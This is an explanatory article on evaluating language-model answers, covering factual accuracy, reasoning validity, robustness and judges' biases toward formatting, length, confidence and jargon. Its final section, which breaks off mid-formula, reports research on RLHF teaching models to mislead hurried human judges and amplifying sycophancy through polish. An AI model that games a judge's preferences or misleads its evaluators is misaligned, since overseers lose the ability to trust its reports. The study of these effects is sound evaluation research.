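# Judging Whether a Language Model's Answer Is Better: Factual Accuracy, Problem-Solving Success, Reasoning Validity and Robustness

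## Four properties of an answer and how they come apart

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a question or an instruction. To find out which of two models answers better, people who build or buy them usually collect answers from both and have a person or another model judge which are better. That judgment combines several properties. An answer may contain only true statements and still fail to solve the problem, or it may solve the problem by a method that makes no sense. It may also be preferred because it is longer or sounds more expert. Measuring these properties separately requires a definition of each.

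*Factual accuracy* is the share of an answer's checkable claims, those someone could look up or calculate, that are true. An answer with eighteen true claims out of twenty is 90% accurate. For short questions that call for a single fact, factual accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly. *Problem-solving success* is whether the final result does what the task asked, whatever the explanation says. A program that does its job succeeds even if its comments are nonsense. *Reasoning validity* is whether each step follows from the premises and earlier steps, and the conclusion follows from the steps. *Held-out robustness* is whether the model still succeeds on problems it has not seen and on altered versions of problems it has solved. A controlled alteration of this kind is called a *perturbation*. Robustness can't be judged from a single answer because it requires testing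 the model on further problems.

*Presentation* is the length, formatting, tone, density and vocabulary of an answer, as distinct from what the answer claims. It needs its own name because it sways judges.

### The vocabulary of judging

A *judge* is the person or model that scores or compares answers. A *pointwise* judge scores each answer on its own, while a *pairwise* judge chooses between two. A pairwise judge who isn't allowed to declare a tie must pick a winner even when both answers are wrong, so a model can have a high win rate and a low success rate.

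An *answer key* is a verified answer that a judge compares other answers to. A *rubric* is a list of criteria, fixed in advance, that the judge marks one by one. If the task is to simplify 16/64, the key is 1/4, and a rubric might include two criteria, that the answer names a common factor and that it divides both numbers by that factor.

The *false positive rate* of a judge is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as right:

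false positive rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are right, and that a judge accepts all 80 along with 5 of the 20 wrong ones. The judge agrees with the answer key 95% of the time but has a false positive rate of 25%.

### A wrong rule that passes its test

A student simplifying 16/64 strikes out the six in each number and writes 1/4. The answer is right, but the step is invalid because cancelling means removing a common factor of the numerator and denominator. The six is only a digit in each number, standing for 6 in 16 and 60 in 64.

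The mathematician Doron Zeilberger writes in his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017) that Haim Shapira, who writes popular books on game theory, once "simplified" 16/64 this way in front of a probability class in an engineering faculty. No student commented on it for more than a minute and a half. The story is secondhand, and some of the students may not have been looking. Ekhad also recommends the example as a reply to students who want credit for a right answer reached by a wrong method.

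The rule also correctly turns 19/95 into 1/5, 26/65 into 2/5 and 49/98 into 4/8. According to Weisstein's *Anomalous Cancellation*, these and 16/64 are the only proper fractions with two-digit numerator and denominator on which it works. The rule would score 100% on a test of these four fractions, but it turns 12/24 into 1/4, and the right answer is 1/2.

The algebra explains both the successes and the failure. Write the numerator with digits a and b, and the denominator with digits b and c, so that b is the digit to strike. The equation that Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, quote for such fractions becomes, in base ten,

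(10a + b)c = a(10b + c), or c = 10ab / (9a + b).

For a = 1 and b = 6 this gives c = 60/15 = 4, hence 16/64. For a = 1 and b = 2 it gives 20/11, which is not a digit, so the rule fails on every fraction with numerator 12 and a denominator that starts with 2. Excluding zeros, there are 360 proper fractions of this shape, and the rule is right on 4 of them, about 1%. Its successes also depend on the base in which the numbers are written, which could not be true of a sound rule about ratios. Saha and colleagues prove that cancellations of this kind exist only in bases that are not prime, so there are none in base seven.

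The rule also gives 1/4 for 12/24 every time, so a tester who checked only whether the answer stays the same on repeated asking would find nothing wrong. Robustness requires that the answer stay correct while the problem changes, and models can fail this requirement even on questions they could otherwise answer. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, 38 models answered 60 tasks with and without an added misleading passage. The passage lowered the share of correct answers from 62.2% to 49.1%.

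### Changing one property at a time

Small changes to the worked fraction example show how the other properties can differ. Consider the answer "64 is four times 16, so the answer is 4". The supporting statement is true, but the result is wrong because the student turned the fraction upside down. Factual accuracy is 100% if the checker counts only the supporting claims and leaves the final result to the measure of success. If the checker also counts the final result as a claim, the two measures overlap and one mistake lowers both scores.

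An answer can also combine a correct derivation with a false remark: "16 divided by 16 is 1, and 64 divided by 16 is 4, so the fraction is 1/4. Incidentally, 64 is a perfect square but not a perfect cube." The last claim is false because 64 is the cube of 4. Three of the four supporting claims are true, so factual accuracy is 75%. The answer still solves the problem, and its reasoning is valid because the derivation doesn't use the remark.

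An answer's presentation can change without affecting any of these four properties. The student's solution in plain words is "There is a 6 above and a 6 below; strike them out and 1/4 is left." A grander version might read "By elimination of the symbol 6, common to the numeral strings of dividend and divisor, the quotient contracts to the representation 1/4." A judge who prefers the second version is responding to its vocabulary, because it makes the same true claims, reaches the same right result by the same invalid step, and will fail on 12/24 in the same way.

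### Right answers and valid reasoning

Crossing the result with the reasoning gives four cases, each of which can occur with the same fraction.

| Answer to "simplify 16/64" | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Divide 16 and 64 by 16 to get 1/4 | Strike out the two sixes to get 1/4 |
| Wrong | Misread the fraction as 16/48, divide both numbers by 16, get 1/3 | "64 is four times 16, so the answer is 4" |

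The combination in the lower left cell is familiar in logic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. One of its examples starts from the premises that every toaster is made of gold and that anything made of gold can travel through time, and concludes that toasters can travel through time. This argument is valid but unsound, because its premises are false. The student who misread 64 as 48 also reasoned validly from a false premise. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), who survey ways to score written reasoning in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, would call this a failure of *groundedness*, meaning that a step contradicts the information in the question.

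An example from the encyclopedia fits the upper right cell. Popes live at the Vatican, and John Paul II lives there, so he must be a pope. Every statement was true when he was pope, but the same form of argument would also prove that the Earth is a basketball, since both are round. The fraction 12/24 tests the digit rule in the same way, by applying it to a new case to see whether it fails. A right answer therefore doesn't guarantee that the steps were valid, although valid steps from true premises do guarantee a right answer.

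Lee and Hockenmaier report that invalid reasoning with a correct answer was easy to find on hard problems in ProcessBench, a collection of model solutions with the errors marked. It reached 51.8% on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

Judges have particular trouble with correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took worked solutions to mathematics problems, kept the correct answers and spoiled the reasoning. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted a necessary step, or had a model write a circular argument. For comparison, they added solutions from the upper left and lower right cells. Nine models then graded every solution from 0 to 3, with a 3 counted as "flawless". The models graded at least 90% of the comparison solutions correctly. Frontier models passed between 17% and 48%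 of the spoiled solutions as flawless, and OpenAI's older o1 passed about three in four. In a further experiment on four models with public weights, the researchers took spoiled solutions that a model had accepted and raised the final answer by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. Between 50% and 87% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model, so the final answer was deciding verdicts that were supposed to be about the reasoning.

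One of the circular solutions was for a problem about a boy with 60 toy vehicles, twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cited a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserted, without deriving it, that there must be 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation that it did not contain. The grade is partly defensible because the solution included a valid check that 20 trucks and twice as many cars add up to 60.

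Some of the measured failure also depends on what "valid" means. All nine models did poorly on solutions with a deleted step, and the human graders in the same study were close to chance on them. Lee and Hockenmaier would call the step after such a gap valid, since a reader can still deduce it from the question and the earlier steps, but would fault its *coherence*. Sun and colleagues had told the graders, with examples, to mark gaps down, so the models did fail to follow an instruction. But a gap is a different kind of defect from striking out digits, and a rubric for reasoning has to state how much a step may skip.

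It also has to keep its verdicts on the reasoning and the answer separate. One prompt in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) asks the judge for a single yes or no on whether an answer is correct *and* has correct reasoning. A "yes" places the answer in the upper left cell, but a "no" could mean any of the other three.

### Why answer accuracy leaves reasoning undetermined

Most published "reasoning" scores measure only whether final answers match a key. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), a guide for researchers, objects that quite different processes can produce the same score. A model may have memorised the item. It may have learned an association strong enough to pick the right answer without intermediate steps, which the guide calls comprehension. Or it may reason, which the guide defines as searching through intermediate states, choosing each next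 step and deciding when to stop based on what it has found so far.

Euclid's method, striking out the shared digit, and recalling the answer all score 100% on the four lucky fractions, but only in Euclid's method does the number of steps depend on the problem. Euclid's method finds a common factor by dividing the larger number by the smaller, then the smaller by the remainder, and so on until nothing remains. For 16/64 it stops after one division. For 26/65 it needs two. Dividing 65 by 26 leaves a remainder of 13, which divides 26 exactly, so the common factor is 13 and the fraction simplifies to 2/5. Striking out digits always takes one step, and recalling that 16/64 is 1/4 takes none.

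A score is even harder to interpret when a model has already seen similar problems. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school word problems of a certain type with one that has seen ten thousand. The first may have to work through the next problem, while the second may only need to complete a familiar pattern. Their definition of reasoning is narrower than the everyday one, which would count a single deduction, but the digit rule shows the same problem with scores without relying on their definition.

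Their remedy is to grade the evidence behind a claim that a model reasons. At Level 0 researchers report only final answers. At Level 1 they also publish the written steps, untested. At Level 2 they check the steps and report two figures. Let there be N solutions, and let solution j have T<sub>j</sub> steps, of which g<sub>j</sub> pass the check. Then

$$\text{SVR}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{g_1}{T_1}+\frac{g_2}{T_2}+\dots+\frac{g_N}{T_N}\right),\qquad \text{VSR}=\frac{\text{number of solutions with } g_j=T_j}{N}.$$

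The *step validity rate* (SVR) is the share of good steps in each solution, averaged over all solutions. The *verified solution rate* (VSR) is the share of solutions in which every step is good. Suppose one student simplifies 16/64 by dividing, in two good steps, and another does it by striking out digits, in three steps, one of them bad. Both answers are correct, so answer accuracy is 100%, while SVR is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 83%, and VSR is 50%. VSR comes closer to reasoning validity as logicians understand it, but it is harsh. If a checker counted the false remark about cubes as a step, a good derivation would fail.

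The figures are only as reliable as the checker. Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic, and treat a model judge with a rubric as weaker evidence. The swapped-answer experiment supports this ranking.

### Validity and faithfulness

*Faithfulness* is whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, and it is independent of validity. If a model recalls 16/64 = 1/4 from its training data and then writes out a division of the top and bottom by 16, its reasoning is valid but unfaithful. If it gets 1/4 by striking out the sixes and writes that step down, its reasoning is faithful but invalid. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that many authors use "faithful" to mean consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which is closer to groundedness and validity.

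To test for faithfulness, an experimenter can alter a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. If the written solution says that 64 is 4 times 16, the experimenter changes the 4 to a 5 and lets the model finish. An answer of 1/5 suggests that the model was relying on the step. If the model still writes 1/4, the step may not have affected the answer, although a model that noticed the error and corrected it without saying so would also write 1/4. Nwadike and colleagues call the share of such alterations that have the expected effect the *intervention faithfulness rate*. They concede that written reasoning often does badly on tests of this kind, with answers staying the same even when experimenters cut the reasoning short or insert errors. They regard this as something to measure and improve, not as a reason to stop reading the steps.

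Some critics doubt that "reasoning" applies to a base model, one trained only to continue text. *Position* (2025) reports that such a model, given the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," continues with "Ann had lunch", which does not follow. The same internal circuits had produced valid conclusions from other premises. On this view, the valid conclusions were by-products of pattern completion, and even calling the invalid ones fallacies is a mistake, because it presupposes that the model was trying to be logical. An assessor can still determine whether written steps are valid without deciding what, if anything, the model was trying to do.

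## How tone, length and technical language change a judge's verdict

A judge who prefers "the quotient contracts to the representation 1/4" to "1/4 is left" may be responding to the vocabulary, but one verdict doesn't prove it. The judge may have chosen at random, or may tend to pick whichever answer comes first. To find out, an experimenter writes many pairs of answers that make the same claims and differ in one feature of presentation, such as length. The judge sees the pairs in both orders, or in random order, so that a habit of choosing the first answer can't pass for a taste in style. The experimenter then counts how often the judge prefers the version with the feature. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, turns the count into a score:

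$$b = P(\text{judge prefers the answer with the feature}) - P(\text{judge prefers the answer without it}).$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, and a judge with no net preference scores 0. If a judge compares 50 pairs of answers, picks the longer answer in 30, the shorter in 10 and declares 10 ties, its score for length is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A judge that picks the longer answer in 35 pairs and the shorter in 15, with no ties, also scores 0.4, so the number of ties is worth reporting too.

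A high score shows that the feature breaks ties between equally good answers, but not that it can make a wrong answer beat a right one. To test for that, the experimenter adds the feature only to the wrong answer and counts how often that answer wins. Tie-breaking alone can distort a comparison. If two models are about equally accurate, the more assertive one may win most of the time. It is worse if the feature overrides correctness, because the judge then rewards errors.

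### Confident and hedged answers

Hedging means marking a claim as uncertain with words such as "I think" or "probably". In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) tested whether hedging counts against an answer. They took 320 short factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and wrote an assertive and a hedged version of both answers. They did this in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, which makes 320 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 5,120 answers, half of them right. They used fixed sentence templates so that the assertive and hedged versions made the same claim. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and every prompt included the answer key.

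As a pointwise judge, the model gave the right verdict on 5,110 of 5,120 answers (99.8%). It accepted 99.84% of the correct assertive answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones, so hedging did not make it reject more correct answers. In seven of its ten errors, it accepted "Luna" where the answer key had "Moon", as a human marker might well have done. It rejected the other 2,553 answers that the test counted as wrong.

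As a pairwise judge, the model had to name the more correct answer or declare a tie.

| Pair | Assertive answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged and correct against assertive and wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

When both answers were correct, tone decided almost every verdict (a score of +0.997). The judge could have declared a tie, and it had accepted nearly all of these answers when judging them one at a time. But tone almost never overrode correctness, as an assertive wrong answer beat a hedged correct one in only 2 of 1,280 pairs.

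The pairs of wrong answers suggest why. In these pairs, the judge declared a tie 89% of the time, and its score for assertiveness was only +0.07. If the judge preferred confident answers in general, it should have preferred them here too. Datta and Baitalik suggest that an assertive answer to a short question looks more like the answer key, which is also short and unhedged. When neither answer matches the key, that advantage disappears. They therefore limit their conclusion to short factual questions with a key and don't claim that judges dislike hedging in general.

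Their pilot had suggested a larger penalty for hedging. It used five questions, which gave 20 correct assertive answers and 20 correct hedged ones. The pointwise judge accepted 19 of the assertive answers (95%) and 12 of the hedged ones (60%). The researchers read the errors and found awkward or ambiguous Hindi sentences that the judge could have misread. After they rewrote the templates and added automatic checks, the penalty vanished. The comparison shows how easily badly written hedges can make a judge look biased against hedging, but not how much of the change was due to the templates, because the researchers also went from 5 questions to 320.

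According to Datta and Baitalik, Lee and colleagues (2025) found more bias than this with an earlier English benchmark, EMBER. The model judges in that study marked down answers that expressed uncertainty, even when the content was correct, in both pointwise and pairwise judging. The two studies' results match for pairwise judging but not for pointwise. Datta and Baitalik didn't rerun EMBER's questions, so their repaired templates don't show that EMBER's pointwise penalty was also an artefact. Their own pointwise test was also very easy. The judge was given the answer key and only had to compare two short phrases, so tone was unlikely to affect the verdict much.

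A hedge can be informative if the model really is unsure. A pairwise judge that always breaks ties against hedged answers penalises models for reporting uncertainty, and training on its verdicts would teach them to stop hedging.

### Length and formatting

Soumik ran similar tests of length and formatting on five judges without giving them an answer key. For formatting, he paired the same content in plain prose and in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. For length, he had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 answers to about 2.8 times their original length by elaborating without adding facts. An unbiased judge should call each of these pairs a tie. The last column of the table comes from LLMBar, a published set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal.

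| Judge | Score for markdown | Score for length | Correct choices on LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 66.5% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 73.4% |

Formatting had the largest effect on most judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.76 means that it chose markdown in 76% to 88% of the pairs, depending on how often it declared a tie. GPT-4o had only a slight preference for markdown. Older studies put more emphasis on *position bias*, a preference for the answer in a particular slot. Soumik measured it with pairs of identical answers, and no judge scored above 0.04. He also showed the markdown answer in both positions, so position bias can't explain its advantage.

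The effect of length depended on the judge. Llama and the two Gemini models preferred padded answers, while GPT-4o and Claude didn't. Soumik reads Claude's score of −0.12 as a preference for concise answers, but with 50 pairs it amounts to a net difference of six verdicts. The standard error of such a score can be as high as 0.14, so Claude's result may be due to chance, while the scores of +0.40 and +0.44 are much larger than that error.

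A preference for longer answers can also be reasonable, because longer answers often contain more. To test this, Soumik cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length. Each of the five judges preferred the full version at least 88% of the time. So even the judges that didn't favour padding could recognise an answer that was longer because it was more complete.

An earlier version of the length analysis counted which slot each judge chose, not whether it chose the longer answer. The longer answer was in the first slot in 34 of the 50 pairs. One summary in the paper, apparently left over from that version, still states that every judge prefers concise answers, but the corrected scores contradict this.

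LLMBar comes closer to testing whether appearance can override quality. Its judges failed to pick the better answer in 16.5% to 33.5% of the pairs, counting ties as failures. By the same count, the judge in Datta and Baitalik's experiment failed in only 3 of 1,280 pairs (0.23%) when a hedged correct answer faced an assertive wrong one. The two results are only loosely comparable, because Datta and Baitalik's judge had the answer key and LLMBar doesn't hold content fixed, so some of the errors on LLMBar may have nothing to do with presentation. Still, when Soumik required Claude Sonnet 4 to analyse the answers step by step before deciding, its share of correct choices rose from 74% to 87%, so it was evidently capable of better judgments than its quick verdicts suggested.

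The same instruction also reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Showing each pair in both orders, the usual precaution against position bias, changed the markdown score by at most 0.06. No method that Soumik tried reduced the preference for length in every judge.

### Technical vocabulary and density

The effect of technical language is harder to isolate, because a technical sentence usually makes additional claims. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to the circular solution, which cited a grand-sounding principle. But that solution also had the right final answer, so the vocabulary may not have affected the grade.

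Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, separated jargon from other signs of expertise. Their models didn't grade answers. They read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting figures and then produced an estimate of their own. The experiment therefore measures how much a model trusts a source, which is close to judging but not the same thing. The researchers used three scenarios, about customer retention, advertising returns and the prevalence of a disease, and rewrote one analyst's message in several ways:

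- a bare figure;
- the figure with a description of a suitable method, such as an analysis of 18 months of data from 2,400 accounts;
- the same description with plausible statistics;
- the same description with impossible statistics;
- the figure with jargon from a method that doesn't suit the task, with or without supporting statistics.

To measure the analyst's influence, they calculated

$$\text{SPI}=\frac{\text{model's estimate}-\text{average of the other sources}}{\text{analyst's figure}-\text{average of the other sources}}.$$

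This *Source Preference Index* is 0 if the model follows the other sources and 1 if it follows the analyst. In one case, the other sources put customer retention at about 82%, the analyst put it at 49%, and the model estimated 55%. The index is therefore (55 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.82, which means the model's estimate was much closer to the analyst's figure.

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, citing a suitable method with plausible statistics raised the index by 0.445 on average compared with giving a figure alone. Misplaced jargon had a negligible effect. In a follow-up, Pradhan and Goley asked the models to name the most credible source. The table gives the percentage of cases in which they named the analyst; a random choice among four sources would give 25%.

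| Analyst's message | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3 32B | OLMo 3.1 Think | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare figure | 14 | 30 | 23 | 7 | 9 | 36 |
| Suitable method | 74 | 92 | 97 | 62 | 98 | 97 |
| Suitable method, plausible statistics | 93 | 98 | 99 | 78 | 99 | 100 |
| Suitable method, impossible statistics | 90 | 90 | 84 | 76 | 100 | 98 |
| Misplaced jargon with statistics | 26 | 28 | 34 | 26 | 78 | 37 |

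Misplaced jargon made almost no difference for Sonnet and GPT-5.4. But OLMo, a model with public weights, named the analyst in 78% of cases when the message contained such jargon, compared with 9% when it contained only a figure.

Neither the length of a message nor its density of technical terms explains the pattern. In the retention scenario, the bare message had 63 characters, the one with misplaced jargon 154 and the one with a suitable method 166. The last two were almost equally long, but only the one with a suitable method persuaded most of the models. Pradhan and Goley also calculated what share of the words in each message came from a list of 39 technical terms. The message with misplaced jargon had a higher share than the one with a suitable method in two of the three scenarios, at 15.4% against 7.1% for retention and 14.0% against 11.3% for advertising. If density alone were persuasive,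 the misplaced jargon should have won in both.

The researchers used the same count as a control when they studied the models' internal activity. They trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen and OLMo to tell suitable methods from misplaced ones in one scenario, then tested it on another. It scored 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for OLMo, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A classifier given only the density of jargon scored 0.33, which means it usually mistook one kind of method for the other. After the researchers removed the effect of density from the activations, the scores were 0.93 for Qwen and 0.89 for OLMo. So these models represent something about the method beyond the number of technical words, although this doesn't show how they reach a verdict.

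It is reasonable to trust someone who describes a suitable method, unless the numbers they report are impossible. In the retention scenario, the analyst reported 75% retention with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that the data reasonably allow) of 74.97% to 75.03%. With 2,400 accounts, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, more than fifty times as wide as the one reported. Averaged over all models and scenarios, impossible statistics still gave the analyst about 74% of the extra influence that plausible ones did.

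Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can spot bad statistics but don't use this ability when they weigh several sources. To test this ability, they gave the models only the analyst's claim and asked for a statistical review. All six models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted only reviews that named the actual flaw. In the retention scenario, the models named it at least 95% of the time.

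The fabricated numbers also had the least effect in that scenario. Pradhan and Goley calculated each source's share of the total influence on the estimate, pooled over all the patterns of agreement in the chat. The analyst's share of influence on Opus 4.5 was 60% with a method and no statistics, 72% with plausible statistics added and 60% with impossible ones. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 45%, 62% and 46%. Adding the impossible interval to the method therefore barely changed the analyst's share for either model.

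The advertising scenario is weak evidence for a different reason. Its flaw was a p-value too small for the experiment described (a p-value measures how surprising a result would be by chance). The models identified this flaw in at most 23% of reviews, so most of them probably couldn't detect it in any setting. The disease scenario supports Pradhan and Goley's conclusion best. Opus identified its flaw, a correlation too high for such noisy data, in 96% of reviews. Yet in the chat, the analyst's share of influence on Opus rose from 75% with a plausible correlation to 84% with the flawed one.

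Models that noticed a flaw didn't always discount the source. In the retention scenario, the five models with readable reasoning questioned the impossible interval in 12% to 29% of cases, but usually still endorsed the analyst. Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Something seems off" about one such interval and still gave the analyst's figure significant weight.

A checklist that named the relevant statistical checks helped some models. GPT-5.4's index fell from 0.48 to 0.26 for impossible statistics but only from 0.58 to 0.54 for valid ones, and Opus showed a similar but smaller difference. Pradhan and Goley describe the effect as blanket scepticism because trust in valid statistics also fell, but this understates the checklist's benefit for the strongest models. Qwen, however, trusted both kinds of statistics more after reading the checklist.

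### Claimed authority

The same experiment tested seniority. In half of the chats, the most senior participant mentioned a meeting of the investment committee or a briefing for public officials, and in the other half the message gave the same opinion without these references. Signs of rank had no measurable effect on the analyst's average influence, and the largest change for any model was 0.013 on the index. Disclosing a source's conflict of interest raised the analyst's influence by 0.018 on average, also far less than the 0.445 from a described method.

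This doesn't rule out other effects of authority. Datta and Baitalik cite a study by Chen and colleagues (2024) that found authority bias in both human and model judges. A mention of rank in a chat is a weaker cue than, say, a list of references attached to an answer. The models in Pradhan and Goley's chats were also choosing among four sources with different figures, so they had plenty of other information to consider.

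### How much presentation counts in ordinary comparisons

Two real answers usually differ in many ways at once. To see how judges weigh these differences, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets and had 21 models choose the better answer in each pair. In separate prompts, the researchers asked each model which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, from factual accuracy to humour. They asked each of these questions with the answers in both orders and kept only consistent replies.

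They then fitted a formula that predicts a judge's overall choice from its replies about the attributes:

$$P(\text{judge prefers A}) = \sigma(\beta + w_1d_1 + w_2d_2 + \dots + w_{87}d_{87}), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here d<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the judge finds more of attribute k in answer A, −1 if it finds more in B, and 0 if its reply is unclear or inconsistent. The weight w<sub>k</sub> measures how strongly the attribute predicts the choice, and the constant β accounts for any general preference for A or B. To compare judges, the researchers took the absolute value of each weight and divided it by the judge's average, so an attribute of average importance scores 1.

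The table shows these weights for the attributes most relevant here. The middle column shows how often the answer with more of the attribute was the one the dataset labelled as better. Depending on the dataset, the label came from people, another model or a benchmark's own criteria. An attribute unrelated to the label would score 50%.

| Attribute | Match with the dataset's label | Weight in the judges' choices |
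|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the final answer | 78.8% | 3.94 |
| Factual accuracy | 73.7% | 1.15 |
| Information density | 67.0% | 0.70 |
| Confidence | 65.2% | 0.83 |
| Technicality | 63.7% | 0.51 |
| Formatting | 61.2% | 0.41 |
| Verbosity | 58.7% | 0.80 |
| Conciseness | 54.7% | 1.29 |
| Hedging | 54.3% | 0.57 |

On these figures, the correctness of the final answer counts almost eight times as much as technicality. Technical and dense answers win more than half the time, but partly because they tend to have other merits. Mistral-Small-24B is one exception among the judges. When Cao and colleagues fitted each judge's choices to a shared set of attribute judgments, formatting had the largest positive weight for that model.

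The weights may understate the influence of presentation. Several of the 87 attributes overlap, so the formula can spread the effect of length over verbosity, elaboration, detail and depth. "Correctness" also means correctness as the judge sees it, so if technical language makes a wrong answer look right, the formula will attribute the judge's choice to correctness. A fixed-content experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter knows which answers are right.

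When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed 93% of the time on which answer was more technical, and about as often on which was more verbose. They agreed only 66% of the time on which answer had the correct final result and 64% of the time on which was more factually accurate, where chance would give about 50%. Judges therefore recognise how an answer is presented much more easily than whether it is true. A judge that can't tell which answer is right may choose based on presentation instead, although these data can't show whether that happened.

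Whether longer answers tend to win also depends on the dataset. The more verbose answer was the labelled winner 79% of the time in Nectar, where the labels come from a model, but 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, where they come from a benchmark. A judge that favours long answers would therefore look good on Nectar and bad on PPE Best-of-K.

The 21 judges include recent models with public weights, such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but not the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The judges in Soumik's and in Datta and Baitalik's experiments are older. Their scores are a reason to test a current judge before relying on it, but they are poor predictors of the result, since the five judges in Soumik's study differed from one another by as much as 0.66 on markdown.

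### Human judges

Readers may find formatted text easier to use, so a preference for markdown may not be purely a bias. Soumik had two people compare 30 of his pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. Two people are too few to show how readers in general feel about bullet points, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of these judges overvalued them. People may also tolerate hedging more than model judges do. Datta and Baitalik collected no human judgments of their own, but they cite evidence from EMBER's creators that people penalise expressions of uncertainty much less.

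Technical decoration impresses people, according to two psychological studies that Pradhan and Goley cite. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) found that irrelevant neuroscience made flawed explanations more convincing, and Eriksson (2012) found that meaningless equations made research seem better to people without expertise in the subject. Misplaced jargon didn't sway most of the models Pradhan and Goley tested, so models may do better than people on this point. Pradhan and Goley also say that obviously impossible precision puts people off but not models. They tested only models, so that contrast rests on separate experiments with different materials.

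People also disagree about how much each quality should count. Cao and colleagues asked seven people to compare 21 pairs of answers, chosen mostly because model judges had split over them. Any two raters agreed 93% of the time on which answer had more of a given quality, such as humour or detail, but only 58% of the time on which answer was better. The pairs were too few and unusual for these figures to describe human judgment in general, but they show that people can largely agree on the qualities of two answers and still prefer different ones. This makes a preference given without reasons hard to interpret, even when it comes from a person.

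## What training on human approval does to wrong answers

A judge's preference for polished answers can change which answer wins a comparison. It matters more when developers train a model on the judge's verdicts, because it then also changes what the model writes and may make the model's errors harder for the same judges to catch.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The usual way to train on verdicts is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which has four steps:

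1. Developers start with a model that can already answer questions, usually because they have trained it to imitate good examples.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
3. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to the other.
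4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point.

The prediction in step 3 is usually P(A preferred to B) = σ(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>), where σ is the same S-shaped function that Cao and colleagues used for judges' choices. An answer that scores one point higher than the other should be preferred about 73% of the time.

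*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards in this process. *True correctness* is what the developers want, and establishing it takes either a full set of tests or experts with no time limit. *Human judgment* is the verdict of one person with limited time. The *learned proxy* is the automatic score used in training, because people can't rate every answer the model writes. Training raises the proxy directly, and raises the other two only to the extent that they correlate with it.

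A formula shows how they can separate. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the known result of step 4 in the ideal case:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}.$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, β sets how strongly training favors answers with higher reward, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, a fifth of the right answers and a fifth of the wrong ones are polished, and the proxy rewards only polish. Let the factor e<sup>βr</sup> be 4 for polished answers and 1 for plain ones.

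| Answer | Before training | Factor | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, plain | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| Right, polished | 10% | 4 | 25% |
| Wrong, plain | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| Wrong, polished | 10% | 4 | 25% |

In this example, training raises the share of polished answers from 20% to 50%, while half of the answers are still right. If a hurried judge accepts 80% of polished answers and 40% of plain ones, approval rises from 48% to 60%, and so does the judge's false positive rate.

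Shapira and colleagues prove that the share of answers with any given property changes by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{property},\,e^{\beta r})}{Z},$$

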